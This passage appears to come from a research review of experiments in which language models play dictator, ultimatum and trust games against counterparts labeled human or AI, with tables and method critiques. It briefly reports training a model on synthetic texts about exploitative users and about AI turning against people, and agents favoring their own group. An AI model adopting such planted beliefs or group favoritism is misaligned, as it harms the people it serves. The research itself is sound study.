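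If the effects were positive across all ten wordings but uneven in size, such as +3, +14, +6 and +9 points, that would count strongly against the wording view. Effects with mixed signs, such as +12, −9, +4 and −11, would support it, especially if a new set of paraphrases also produced mixed signs. The signs might also depend on some feature of the text. For example, a model might favor AIs whenever the prompt calls it an AI and favor humans otherwise. Neither random wording effects nor a single fixed preference would explain that pattern. It would reflect how the model represents its own role, which researchers could test separately.

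A comparison with meaningless labels would help interpret small effects. Soffer and colleagues found that the colors of invented teams changed conformity more than the words "AI" and "human" did. If gifts to "Participant A" and "Participant B" differ as much as gifts to recipients labeled human and AI, there is little reason to attribute the human-AI difference to what the labels mean. Models that always give half would show no difference in either comparison, so the test needs a version of the game in which gifts vary.

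All five of Gu's models offered humans more, but this doesn't rule out an effect of wording, because the models received the same set of prompts and those trained on similar text may react the same way to a particular phrase. Xie and colleagues' trust game and the group-bargaining experiment provide stronger evidence, since models also favored humans there under different prompts. However, choices in those games may depend on what a model expects its counterpart to do. In the dictator game, where such expectations should not matter, text-davinci-003 gave more to AIs.

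## Whether the difference runs the same way across models, stakes and roles

If models favor AIs, the label effect should be negative in most models and at most stakes, and if they favor humans, it should be positive. Under the other two views, the sign could vary. Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game is a good test of whether the sign is consistent, since it varies the model, the sum and the role within one game.

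### Six models at four stakes

Araujo and Uhlig tested GPT-5 mini through OpenAI's online service and five open models on a laptop: Gemma 3, Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In one role, the model divided money between itself and either "a person" or "another artificial intelligence model". In the other, it advised a human user who had to divide the money with a human or an AI. The sums were $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000, so each model received 16 different prompts.

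To summarize the answers, Araujo and Uhlig fitted straight lines to each model's offers as the stake rises. Let *a* be the number of tenfold steps above $10, so that *a* is 0 at $10 and 3 at $10,000. When a model plays for itself, its fitted offer to an AI is

c + ma

and its fitted offer to a person is

(c + r) + (m + q)a

Subtracting the first from the second gives a label effect of r + qa, where r is the label effect at $10, q is how much it changes each time the stake grows tenfold, and a is the number of tenfold increases above $10. For Gemma, r is −39 and q is +21, so the label effect is −39 points at $10 and −39 + 3 × 21 = +24 points at $10,000. The table shows the same calculation for all six models, in percentage points of the money.

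| Model | $10 | Change per tenfold step | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −4 | +16 | +12 | +28 | +44 | +20 |
| Gemma 3 | −39 | +21 | −18 | +3 | +24 | −8 |
| GPT-5 mini | +8 | +2 | +10 | +12 | +13 | +11 |
| Small Llama | +13 | +13 | +26 | +39 | +52 | +33 |
| Large Llama | +21 | −32 | −11 | −43 | −75 | −27 |
| Mistral | +21 | −4 | +17 | +13 | +9 | +15 |

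An average can describe such a row poorly. Gemma's average of −8 suggests a mild preference for AIs, but its fitted line shows a strong preference for AIs at low stakes and for humans at high stakes, crossing zero at about $720. The large Llama is a more extreme case, with fitted values for one role alone running from +21 to −75. When Araujo and Uhlig pool all its stakes and both roles, they find a label effect of −1.8 points, which they cannot distinguish from zero.

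### Jumps that look like slopes

Some of these reversals result from fitting straight lines to the offers rather than from the models' behavior. For the large Llama, the fitted offer is 113% of the money to a person at $10 and 107% to an AI at $10,000, but no real offer can exceed 100%.

Most of these models gave almost the same number each time they answered a given prompt, usually a round one. A model that jumps from one round number to another does not follow a straight line. The large Llama's actual offers are fairly easy to work out because Araujo and Uhlig also report that it gave up an average of 96.3% of its possible earnings against an AI and 96.7% against a person. The offers below reproduce both of those figures and both fitted lines exactly.

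| Counterpart | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 100% | 100% | No usable answers |
| Person | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If these were the offers, the label made no difference at any stake where offers to a person and an AI can be compared. At $10,000 the model offered the person nothing, and there is no offer to an AI for comparison. The −75 is then the difference between one line extended past its data and another bent by a single sudden drop. It is the largest negative label effect among models playing for themselves, but it would not support the in-group account.

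DeepSeek's −4 at $10 is doubtful for a similar reason. Its fitted offer to a person is 50% at every stake, while its fitted offer to an AI falls from 54% at $10 to 38%, 22% and 6% as the stakes rise. Actual offers to an AI of 50%, 50%, 10% and 10% would produce exactly the same fitted values. In that case, the label effect would be zero at the two lower stakes and +40 at the two higher ones, so it would never favor AIs.

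Gemma's reversal is harder to dismiss, because its lines stay within the range of possible offers at every stake and the gaps at both ends are large. Among models playing for themselves, then, probably only one of the three apparent changes of sign is real. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini, the small Llama and Mistral offered people more on average, the large Llama showed no measurable difference, and Gemma offered people more at some stakes and AIs more at others. The direction of the difference is therefore more consistent than the coefficients suggest, though its size still varies a great deal.

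If responders judge an offer by its share of the total, the size of the stake should in theory not affect the share offered. DeepSeek's offers depart from this when the counterpart is an AI, falling as the stake grows, but its offers to people do not fall. This may be because a larger sum makes the game look more like a serious business problem, for which the textbook answer is to offer an AI very little. Stakes can also affect offers when the counterpart's label does not vary. Polachek and colleagues described the counterpart the same way throughout and found that four of their ten models were more generous than people at some stakes and less generous at others.

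### Playing for itself or advising a user

The role often matters more than the label. According to the fitted lines, the large Llama offers an AI about 92% of $10 when it plays for itself. When it advises a human, it recommends offering about 72 percentage points less on average. The first column of figures below gives this change for every model, and the other two give the label effect in each role, averaged over the stakes.

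| Model | Change in offer when advising | Label effect, playing for itself | Label effect, advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −13 | +20 | +37 |
| Gemma 3 | −1 | −8 | −40 |
| GPT-5 mini | −10 | +11 | +3 |
| Small Llama | −5 | +33 | +1 |
| Large Llama | −72 | About 0 (fitted: −22) | +15 |
| Mistral | +1 | +15 | +1 |

(The large Llama's fitted average differs from the −27 in the earlier table because this regression gives it the same slope under both labels.)

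Four models protect the user's money better than their own, as one would expect of an assistant, while Gemma and Mistral protect both about equally. The effect of labeling the counterpart human or AI changes less predictably. When the models play for the user, this effect nearly disappears in GPT-5 mini, the small Llama and Mistral, but grows in DeepSeek and Gemma, in opposite directions.

Gemma is the only model here that gives AIs more on average, but its figures fit poorly with the view that models favor AIs as their own group. The tendency is strongest when Gemma is helping a person, whereas group loyalty should make it strongest when the prompt casts Gemma as an AI dealing with "another" AI. In the fitted lines, Gemma advises a user with $10,000 to offer about 86% to an AI but only 7% to another human. Loyalty to other AIs is a strange explanation for this advice, since the user would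 be the one paying.

But the two roles also differ in wording. When a model plays for itself, the prompt calls the human counterpart "a person". When it advises a user, the prompt says the user has money to divide with "someone else", which implies a human without saying so. The question also changes from how much the model proposes to how much the user should propose. The advising column therefore compares an AI label with no label, and expecting the two columns to match assumes that models treat "someone else" exactly like "a person".

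### What the same models demand

Araujo and Uhlig also asked each model for the minimum offer it would accept from a human or an AI. A model that gives weight to a human's payoff should offer humans more and accept less from them. The table compares these two behaviors for models playing for themselves. A positive figure in the last column means the model demanded more from a human proposer than from an AI.

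| Model | Extra offered to a human | Extra demanded from a human |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +20 | +6 |
| Gemma 3 | −8 | −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | +11 | +1 |
| Small Llama | +33 | +43 |
| Large Llama | About 0 | −25 |
| Mistral | +15 | 0 |

None of the six models is more generous to people than to AIs both when making offers and when responding to them. The small Llama is the clearest case. It offers people far more than it offers AIs, but it accepts no less than half from a person and will take much less from an AI. This looks more like two ways of playing the game than like kindness to humans. The model favors even splits when a person is involved, and with another AI it plays closer to the textbook solution, in which low offers are made and accepted. DeepSeek shows the same pattern, though less strongly.

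The large Llama model shows the reverse pattern. The minimum offer it accepts from people stays near zero at every stake, but the minimum it accepts from AIs rises steeply as the sum grows. If the model were responding to group membership, it would be demanding more from its own group than from outsiders. GPT-5 mini and Mistral add little evidence about the direction of the difference, because GPT-5 mini accepts almost any offer and Mistral requires about half, whether the counterpart is a person or an AI.

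### How many observations there are

Araujo and Uhlig report between 779 and 1,600 usable offers per model. They calculate standard errors as if every reply were independent, although repeats of one prompt add little information. The results above come from 16 prompts per model, which the regression uses to estimate eight coefficients. Within one role, the estimate of how a label effect changes with the stake uses four pairs of prompts.

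The reported precision can be misleading, as DeepSeek's gap at $10 shows. Its coefficient is −4.00 with a standard error of 0.59, almost seven standard errors from zero. But if DeepSeek offered half to both counterparts, the true gap was zero, and the coefficient is wrong because the line does not fit the jump. Reporting the average offer for each prompt would correct this error, while running more repetitions would not.

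Missing answers cause a second problem. The paper describes 50 repetitions of each prompt, which would give 800 answers per model, but the totals show that the researchers asked several models more often than that and repeated some prompts more than others. DeepSeek gave 1,450 usable offers but only 710 usable minimums, and the small Llama gave 1,200 and 597. Some combinations have no usable answers, which leaves blanks in the tables for responders. In the advising role, the small Llama's fitted line for an AI counterpart reaches −50% at $10,000, which is impossible and makes sense only if the line extends well past the stakes with data.

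The missing answers may not be random either. Every model except DeepSeek had to fit its answer and rationale within 200 tokens, so a model that wrote longer rationales when the counterpart was labeled human would lose more answers under that label. The paper does not report discarded replies by label, so readers can't check whether this happened.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 experiments from leading journals and conferences and found that only four reported the share of invalid answers. In their own tests with four models, replacing open-ended answers with multiple-choice options significantly changed the models' choices in about half of the games, which included the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games. An answer format that affects which responses are valid can therefore also affect the choices models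 make in their valid responses.

### The later replication with one sign

When Gu repeated the experiment in June 2026 with five chat products, all five offered humans more than AIs, by averages of 4 to 25 points. In the earlier study, the comparable averages for the six models, pooled over stakes and roles, were +27, +13, +7, +7, −2 and −24. Four of the six were clearly positive, so the contrast between the studies is smaller than it first appears. If each new model had the same two-in-three chance of a positive average, all five would be positive about 13% of the time even if nothing about models had changed. A model with an average of +4 could also still offer humans less at some stakes.

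Fewer repetitions cannot explain the agreement. Gu used ten per configuration, and smaller samples make stray negative results more likely.

The kind of model may better explain the difference. Five of the six earlier models were open ones small enough to run on a laptop, and Gemma, whose results were the clear exception, ran in a compressed version. GPT-5 mini was the only commercial model, and when it played for itself it already offered people more at every stake. Google makes both Gemma and the Gemini products that Gu tested, so the company's general approach to training is unlikely to explain why Gemma differed. Chat products also come with hidden instructions from their makers, which could push different models toward similar behavior. The five products are not five independent cases, because two are versions of Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

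Gu also found that minimum acceptable offers fell as the stakes rose in all five products, but the effect of stakes on proposals varied by product. The earlier reversals were in proposals, so the gap between human-labeled and AI-labeled counterparts at each stake would be more informative here than the average gap.

The two studies differ much more in how acting for a human changed the models' demands as responders. Gu's products all demanded 11 to 26 points more when acting for a human. In the earlier experiment, five of the six models demanded 0.4 to 11 points less, and only the small Llama demanded more (about 30 points). Whatever caused the reversal, it suggests that the studies' agreement on offers may not last either.

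### A trust game that also asks for forecasts

In the most recent direct test, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (*Social Priors*, 2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B $10 in a trust game and described the receiver as a person, a regular user of AI assistants or an AI agent. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much it expected back if it sent everything. This design comes close to testing the expectations view because it pairs each choice with a forecast.

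The model sent $1.54 to a person and $1.04 to an AI agent, a label effect of +5 points. But it expected $11.30 back from the person and $14.48 from the AI. Both forecasts exceed the $10 sent, so a selfish sender who ignored risk would have sent everything to both. A more cautious one should have sent more to the AI, unless it thought the AI's return was much less certain. The stated forecasts therefore don't explain why the model sent more to the person.

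These results don't show that the model favors humans, though. A person described as using an AI assistant received only $0.42, less than the AI agent and $1.12 less than a person without that description. That $1.12 gap is more than twice the gap between the person and the AI agent. It was much smaller in another version of the game, where the same model sent between $3.30 and $3.80 to both the person and the AI-assistant user.

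Kumar and colleagues mainly studied whether training a model on text about people changes how it treats them. They wrote thousands of synthetic news articles, research papers and forum threads about how people use AI assistants, and trained copies of the model on them. In one set, most users aimed to exploit others. A second set had the same story but didn't describe how the assistants behaved. A third, included for comparison, was about AI systems that turn against people's interests.

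| Version of Qwen3-32B | Sent to a person | Sent to an AI agent | Label effect (points) | Expected from a person | Expected from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1.54 | $1.04 | +5 | $11.30 | $14.48 |
| Exploitative users | $3.47 | $5.29 | −18 | $9.73 | $8.83 |
| Exploitative users, no assistant behavior | $5.14 | $6.47 | −13 | $8.84 | $10.13 |
| Misaligned AI | $2.90 | $1.97 | +9 | $7.52 | $9.86 |

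Training on text about exploitative people turned the label effect negative in both versions of that training, while training on text about untrustworthy AI left it positive. One explanation may be that a model's attitude to each kind of counterpart comes partly from what its training text says about that kind. This would also help explain why results differ across models from different years and companies, since those models learned from different text. The reversal is only suggestive, however, because the trained copies varied. Each figure averages three training runs, and the $3.47 sent to a person has a standard error of $1.22. Oddly, the models trained to distrust people also sent them more money than the original model did.

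In three of the four rows, the model sent more to the counterpart with the lower forecast return. The researchers calculated each forecast from the probabilities the model gave to five ranges of possible return, and the model's decisions may not depend on anything like that forecast. But if expectations drive the label effect in this game, they differ from those implied by the model's stated probabilities.

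### The experiments side by side

Studies have now compared the human and AI labels directly in several games. The table gives the label effect as a share of the money, in percentage points, unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Game | Models | Human label / AI label | What the model played for | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Obradovich | Dictator | text-davinci-003 | The experimenter or a charity / product names of AIs | Real tokens | −10 to −14 |
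| Xie and colleagues | Trust | Several with human personas; Vicuna-33b the main example | "A real person" / "a complicated LLM" | Stated dollars | +12 for Vicuna-33b |
| Araujo and Uhlig | Ultimatum, offers | Six, playing for themselves | "A person" / "another artificial intelligence model" | Stated dollars | +11 to +33 in four, about 0 in one, −39 to +24 in Gemma |
| Gu | Ultimatum, offers | Five chat products | Human / AI | Stated dollars | +4 to +25 |
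| *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* | Group bargaining over ten rounds | AI players | Human / AI | Points | +0.65 points in opening offers |
| Wang and colleagues | Dividing points between two others | GPT-4o mini with student personas | Human outsiders / agent outsiders | Nothing for the divider | About +2.5 points in the equal-penalty table |
| Kim | Guessing two-thirds of the average | 28 from three companies | "Humans" / "other AI models" | Winning the game | Nothing to give; 23 guessed higher against humans |
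| Kumar and colleagues | Trust | Qwen3-32B | Person / AI agent | Stated dollars | +5; −18 and −13 after training on texts about exploitative users |

Most of the signs are positive, across games and across models that have little in common. These results count against the view that models generally favor AIs, which is supported by one withdrawn model and parts of Gemma's record. They also count somewhat against the wording view, because the sign is mostly the same across studies with different prompts. However, nearly all the positive results come from games in which the counterpart can reject, return or retaliate. The dictator game in the first row lacks that complication and has the opposite sign. It is also the only game played for something with value outside the prompt.

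*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers placed hundreds of agents in a network, where each chose whether to cooperate with its neighbors over many rounds. All the neighbors were programs, but the prompt said they "are humans" to match an earlier experiment with people. The researchers report that this description substantially affected the agents' behavior, but they give no figure for the effect and did not try a version that called the neighbors AIs.

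No study appears to have tested the public goods game with both human and AI labels. Long and Teplica never described the partner as a person. The gap is unfortunate because contributing can cost the giver so little that one round under each label could reveal a difference in regard for the partner too small to affect gifts in an ordinary dictator game.

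## Whether the difference survives when giving has a cost

When a model divides points it can't keep, even a very weak preference can produce a large gap between what two recipients get. Suppose it divides ten points to maximize total value, and it values a point for the first recipient at 0.31 and a point for the second at 0.30. It gives all ten to the first. If it could keep the points and valued its own at 1 each, it would give none to either recipient. A fairer test therefore lets the model keep what it doesn't give.

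### Ten points, with and without a share for the divider

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, compared the two situations on fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Chen created about 4,400 small societies, most with eight agents in two groups. The groups had arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and no agent was labeled human or AI. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who had given what to whom. Each agent then made a series of one-shot choices.

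In the no-stake version, the prompt included the line "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." The stake version was identical except that the agent could keep points for itself.

Chen measures favoritism, F, as the points given to the candidate from the agent's own group minus the points given to the other candidate. Two differences matter:

cue effect = F(labels shown, no history) − F(labels hidden, no history)

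history effect = F(labels shown, history) − F(labels shown, no history)

The cue effect is the effect of the group name alone, and the history effect is the further effect of including the log of past rounds. The table shows both for ten of the models, in points out of ten.

| Model | Costless version: cue effect | Costless version: history effect | Stake version: cue effect | Stake version: history effect |
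|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | −0.24 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
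| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models had a cue effect above 3 points in the costless version. The effect fell in all twelve when the models could keep points, from a median of more than 6 points to about 2. Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had almost no cue effect in either version because they usually split the points evenly.

Favoritism fell partly because agents had fewer points to distribute unequally. On nearly every model, agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. An agent that keeps eight points and gives the other two to its own side scores only 2 for favoritism, even though the outsider gets nothing.

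In a smaller test, Chen changed the costless prompt one phrase at a time. When agents could keep points, they kept about four, and the cue effect fell to about 2.6 points. Chen describes the remaining six points as split almost evenly, but a gap of 2.6 means a split of roughly 4.3 to 1.7, or 72% for the agent's own group. For GPT-4.1 mini in the costless version, where the gap was 6.23, that share was about 81%. Favoritism therefore fell much less as a share of the points given away than it did in points.

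The same test shows that wording contributed to the result when giving cost nothing. Deleting "you receive nothing either way" didn't change the payoffs, but the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. Chen suggests that when choosing between two groups costs a model nothing, the choice encourages it to act as a member of its own group.

### Doing what the group was seen to do

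Agents with a history kept much more of their favoritism when giving had a cost. The label and history effects add up to the favoritism of an agent with both. For GPT-4.1 mini, this total is 6.7 points in the costless version and 5.6 in the stake version, and for GPT-5.6 Terra it is 10 in both. On most models, the history effect grew with the number of rounds played. It also extended to strangers who carried a group's label but had never played.

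However, agents with a history also kept less for themselves (between 0 and 2.8 points on most models), so the history effect mixes a change in how much agents give with a change in how they split it. For example, an agent without a history might give away four points, split 3 to 1, while an agent with a history gives away all ten, split 7.5 to 2.5. Favoritism rises from 2 points to 5, even though in both cases the agent's own group gets three quarters of the points given away.

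Chen avoided this problem by scripting the ten rounds instead of letting the agents play them. The agents then made their choices with the option to keep points and with the group labels hidden, though they could still recognize the candidates by their handles, such as A3. The table gives favoritism in points out of ten.

| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other group | Groups favored themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
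|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favoritism nearly disappeared when the agents had seen everyone split evenly. In all eighteen models it reversed when they had seen their own group favor the other group, which loyalty to a group can't explain. When an individual's record conflicted with the group's habit, eleven of the OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest sided with their own group. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behavior they observe, and that in stronger models an individual's record overrides the group's habit.

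GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in live play, where its agents began with even splits and so saw only even histories. After a scripted history in which each group favored itself, it showed 5.6 points of favoritism. Favoritism was 5.0 points when the script contained only other agents' choices and 0.2 when it contained only Astra's own. Opus 5.5 conformed less. It copied generosity toward the other group but mostly did not copy favoritism toward its own.

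In the first round of a new society, models have no history to conform to. The small effect of the label alone may therefore matter more than its size suggests, because it can start a pattern that later rounds reinforce.

Chen repeated both versions of the task with four wordings: the original, plain prose, a compressed list of keys and values, and one that said "team" instead of "group". In the costless version, the cue effect moved by 3 to 5 points across wordings, and "team" raised it to the maximum on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In the version with a stake, the cue effect stayed small under every wording. The history effect was less stable. Plain prose reduced it from 3.77 points to −0.10 on GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 on GPT-4o. On nine stronger models, the history effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings, and Chen makes the full claim about history only for those nine.

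### From team names to "human" and "AI"

Chen's labels were arbitrary team names, so applying the results to human and AI labels is an inference. One reason to accept it is that a small preference between any two recipients, however they are labeled, has a larger effect when the model gives up nothing by acting on it. Wang, Gu and colleagues found their gap between human and agent outsiders under that condition, using GPT-4o mini. In Chen's experiment, the cue effect for the same model fell by almost half once it could keep points.

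Kumar and colleagues reversed Qwen3-32B's label effect by training it on stories about people who exploit others. This resembles Chen's results on history, where an account of how others behave also changed who received more, though Chen's agents read about their group's behavior in a log instead of being trained on it.

The main reason for doubt is that "human" carries meaning that "Blue team" does not. A model's training data includes a great deal about what people need and what they can do with money, and its developers have trained it to treat people well. The only reason to prefer a member of an invented team is membership itself. A cost could therefore remove a preference for Blue team members but leave a preference for humans largely intact.

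One of Chen's later experiments gave agents a meaningful fact about each recipient by listing everyone's wealth in the prompt. Agents with no history chose between two strangers and could also keep points for themselves. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave 1.1 to 2.1 points more to the poorer stranger. So a meaningful difference can affect giving even when agents can keep points, although wealth mattered no more here than a bare team name usually did. Once the agents had a history, the recipient's wealth made practically no difference on twelve of the models.

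Chen's agents also saw both candidates side by side, while most experiments with human and AI labels show the model one counterpart at a time. In the group-bargaining experiment, the gap was larger when proposers faced both kinds of opponent at once.

The difference probably shrinks for human and AI labels too, since much of the shrinkage comes from the structure of the choice and not from what the labels mean. The size of the remaining difference does not carry over from team names. Even for team names, a difference of 2 points out of ten is 20% of the endowment, nearly as large as the widest gap Gu found between offers to humans and AIs.

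### Paying a model in tokens

The points that Chen's agents kept existed only in the prompt. Johnson and Obradovich (2022), in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, tried to give a model a payoff outside the prompt. As in their dictator game, they used text-davinci-003 and paid it in tokens of OpenAI's service.

The experimenter promised to buy X tokens to use the model if it wrote "B", and "somewhere between" 0 and 3X tokens if it wrote "A". Writing "A" is the trusting choice, because a selfish experimenter would then buy nothing. At $0.02 per thousand tokens, X ranged from 265,000 tokens ($5.30) to 810,000 tokens ($16.20) in ten-cent steps, which made 110 trials per condition. One of the two researchers played the experimenter and used personal money, so that being generous would cost the experimenter money.

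In the hypothetical condition, the model was asked to imagine the same offer, and nobody bought anything. A control replaced the experimenter's decision with "a randomizing device" to test whether the model simply favored uncertain payoffs. The table shows how often the model chose "A" in 110 trials.

| Who or what decides after "A" | Experiment 1, real | Experiment 1, hypothetical | Experiment 2, real | Experiment 2, hypothetical |
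|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | 103 | 26 | 77 | 45 |
| A randomizing device | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The model trusted the experimenter more often when the payoff was real, and it almost never took the same gamble with a random device. Johnson and Obradovich point out that one could reasonably have expected the model to claim trust when no tokens were at stake and withdraw it when they were.

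The model could respond only to the text of the prompt. Johnson and Obradovich made the purchases after it had answered, and were still making them when they released the paper because OpenAI limited how fast they could buy. Paying made the promise honest, but the same prompts would have produced the same pattern of answers if they had never paid. The experiment therefore compares a prompt that promises payment with one that begins "Imagine that I hypothetically will buy".

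The wording around the promise probably mattered too. In the first experiment, the hypothetical prompt ended with a question about what the model "would" write "in that hypothetical scenario", while the real one ended with a question about what it "will" write. The second experiment used the same closing question for both, and the gap fell from 70 percentage points to 29. Johnson and Obradovich also automated the second experiment, so the change in question may not explain the whole drop. Each condition also tested only one wording, because its 110 trials differed only in the amounts.

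The experiment found that a promise of payment changed this model's social choices. It cannot show whether labeling a counterpart human or AI has an effect, because there was no AI counterpart and the prompt called the experimenter only "I".

### Whether a model can have a stake

Economists pay participants on the theory that a reward can override other motives if people want more of it and their choices determine how much they get. Before the dictator game, Johnson and Obradovich ran a basic check of whether text-davinci-003 would try to get more tokens. One prompt gave the most tokens for writing the largest number allowed, and the other gave the most for writing 0. The model earned the maximum 87% of the time with the first prompt and 98% with the second, so it was not just copying the largest number in the prompt. It also earned the maximum more often as the number of tokens on offer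 grew.

By this standard, tokens worked as a reward. But the check did not include a version with worthless points, which a model might also maximize if it has learned from text that more pay is better. There is also no evidence in either experiment that a model benefits from being used more. OpenAI received the money, the experimenter could use the output, and text-davinci-003 had more text to process. In the dictator game, endowments ranged from 10 to 1,000 tokens, so the model could give away at most two cents' worth at the price reported for the trust game.

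Wang, Yao and colleagues think researchers cannot pay language models, because models may have no preferences of their own that a payment could satisfy. They still recommend describing a payment rule, so that the instructions match those in human experiments. When they removed the rule from a set of budgeting tasks, the consistency of four models' choices barely changed. They also quote a model's refusal to take part in another study on the grounds that it could not "accept tokens as payment".

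Promises of money don't make models work better either. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt offered $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no pay. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) promised five models a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars for answering hard test questions correctly, and found no meaningful overall improvement.

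Belotti and colleagues attribute their result to the fact that a model can't withhold effort, since each query triggers a fixed computation. This is too strong for reasoning models, which can write more or less before they answer, but it points to a difference between accuracy and giving. A model may already be doing a sum as accurately as it can, so a bonus wouldn't improve its answer. In an allocation, the payoffs are part of the problem. Chen's models gave differently once they could keep points, even though the points were worthless, which fits a model that reasons about payoffs without being motivated by them.

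Even when a cost exists only in the prompt, a model may act differently from how it says it will. In another of Chen's experiments, a rival group persecuted the agent's own group, and a neutral third group was available. No GPT-4.1 or Astra agent said it would leave its group, but all of them gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave when Chen gave them that option.

A stronger test would make giving reduce what the model can do later in the same task. Researchers could give an agent a fixed budget of tokens to finish a long assignment and let it hand some to another worker, labeled human or AI. Every token given away would make the agent less likely to finish. The loss would affect the agent's later work and not just a number in the prompt, though this would not settle whether the model cares about finishing.

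### What giving cost in the human–AI experiments

Most experiments that compare human and AI labels describe a cost that nobody pays. These include the trust games run by Xie and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, and the ultimatum games run by Araujo and Uhlig and by Gu. Their prompts usually present the money as real. Xie and colleagues, for example, told each model "You will receive $10 from the study group", though no one handed over the $10. To the model, this resembles the real condition in Johnson and Obradovich's trust game more than the hypothetical one.

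Giving cost nothing in Chen's design, which inflated the cue effect there. That cannot explain the higher offers to humans here, because these models could keep what they didn't give. But when the prompt attached a cost to giving, the positive label effects persisted only in games where giving could also earn the model more. In the advising role that Araujo and Uhlig tested, the model gives up nothing even within the prompt's scenario, because the money belongs to the user.

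That leaves the dictator game with text-davinci-003, in which giving brought the giver no return and the payments were real. The model favored AIs, but at most two cents were at stake, and the form of the payoff also differed between human and AI recipients.

Researchers could fill this gap by replacing the two team names in Chen's design with "human" and "AI" and running both versions on current models, with no history. If the difference between labels was large when the model had nothing to lose by giving but close to zero when it could keep the points, that would suggest a preference just strong enough to break a tie. A difference that remained when the model could keep the points would mean that the label changes how much the model will give up for a recipient who can't repay it. The researchers should report each label's share of the points given away as well as the difference in points,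 so that a model that keeps more doesn't appear less biased. For models such as Astra that split everything evenly, they would also need to vary how much the recipient gets for each point the model gives up, for example by delivering only half a point.

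## What a labeled game can show about a disposition

If a model gave more to counterparts labeled human under every wording, even when it lost points by giving, the result would be reliable, but it would only describe answers to prompts. Concluding that the model has a disposition to favor humans requires five assumptions: that the model understood the label as the researchers meant it, believed it, did not treat the game as a test, answered as itself, and would act similarly outside the game. If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time.

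### What "a person" and "another AI" imply

The labels also suggest how useful the money would be to the counterpart. A person may have rent to pay, while it is unclear what an AI would do with $10. A model that cared equally about both could therefore give the person more.

Suppose a dictator puts a weight of 0.6 on any counterpart's payoff and 0.4 on its own, but assumes that a dollar does an AI half as much good as it does a person. Giving a dollar to the person gains 0.6 and loses 0.4, so in the Fehr–Schmidt formula the dictator gives half. Giving a dollar to the AI gains 0.3 and still loses 0.4, so the dictator gives nothing. The label effect is +50 points, although the dictator has equal regard for both. The effect could reverse if the prompt described a rich person and an AI with an urgent use for the money.

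Models take other information about a counterpart into account. In one of Chen's experiments, GPT-4.1 gave a member of its own group 6.9 points out of ten in the control condition but 3.9 after that member had a success, on the grounds that a winner needs the points less. GPT-4.1 mini also favored its own group less when the prompt showed everyone's wealth (by 4.0 points) than when the prompt hid it (by 6.7). A label may therefore matter most when the prompt includes nothing else about the counterpart, as in most human–AI games.

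Training data also contains much more about dividing money with people than with AIs. Published dictator game studies report what people usually give to strangers, so a model asked about "a person" might reproduce a figure from those studies. It would have much less to draw on for "another AI", so the gap between the amounts it gives each could partly reflect which experiments economists have published.

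### Whether the model believes the label

The prompt comes from a researcher, and often the counterpart it describes doesn't exist. Some models seem to notice that someone wrote the prompt. In Long and Teplica's first study, Claude Sonnet 4 used the word "human" 53 times across 35 rounds, often to refer to whoever was sending it the rules. It also commented on the repeated reminders of whom it was playing, at one point writing "This is the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules". These remarks appeared in very few of the study's 18,000 rounds, and only when the prompt gave the model's own name as its partner. But Long and Teplica suspected that the reminders had made models skeptical in other rounds too, and removed them from the next study.

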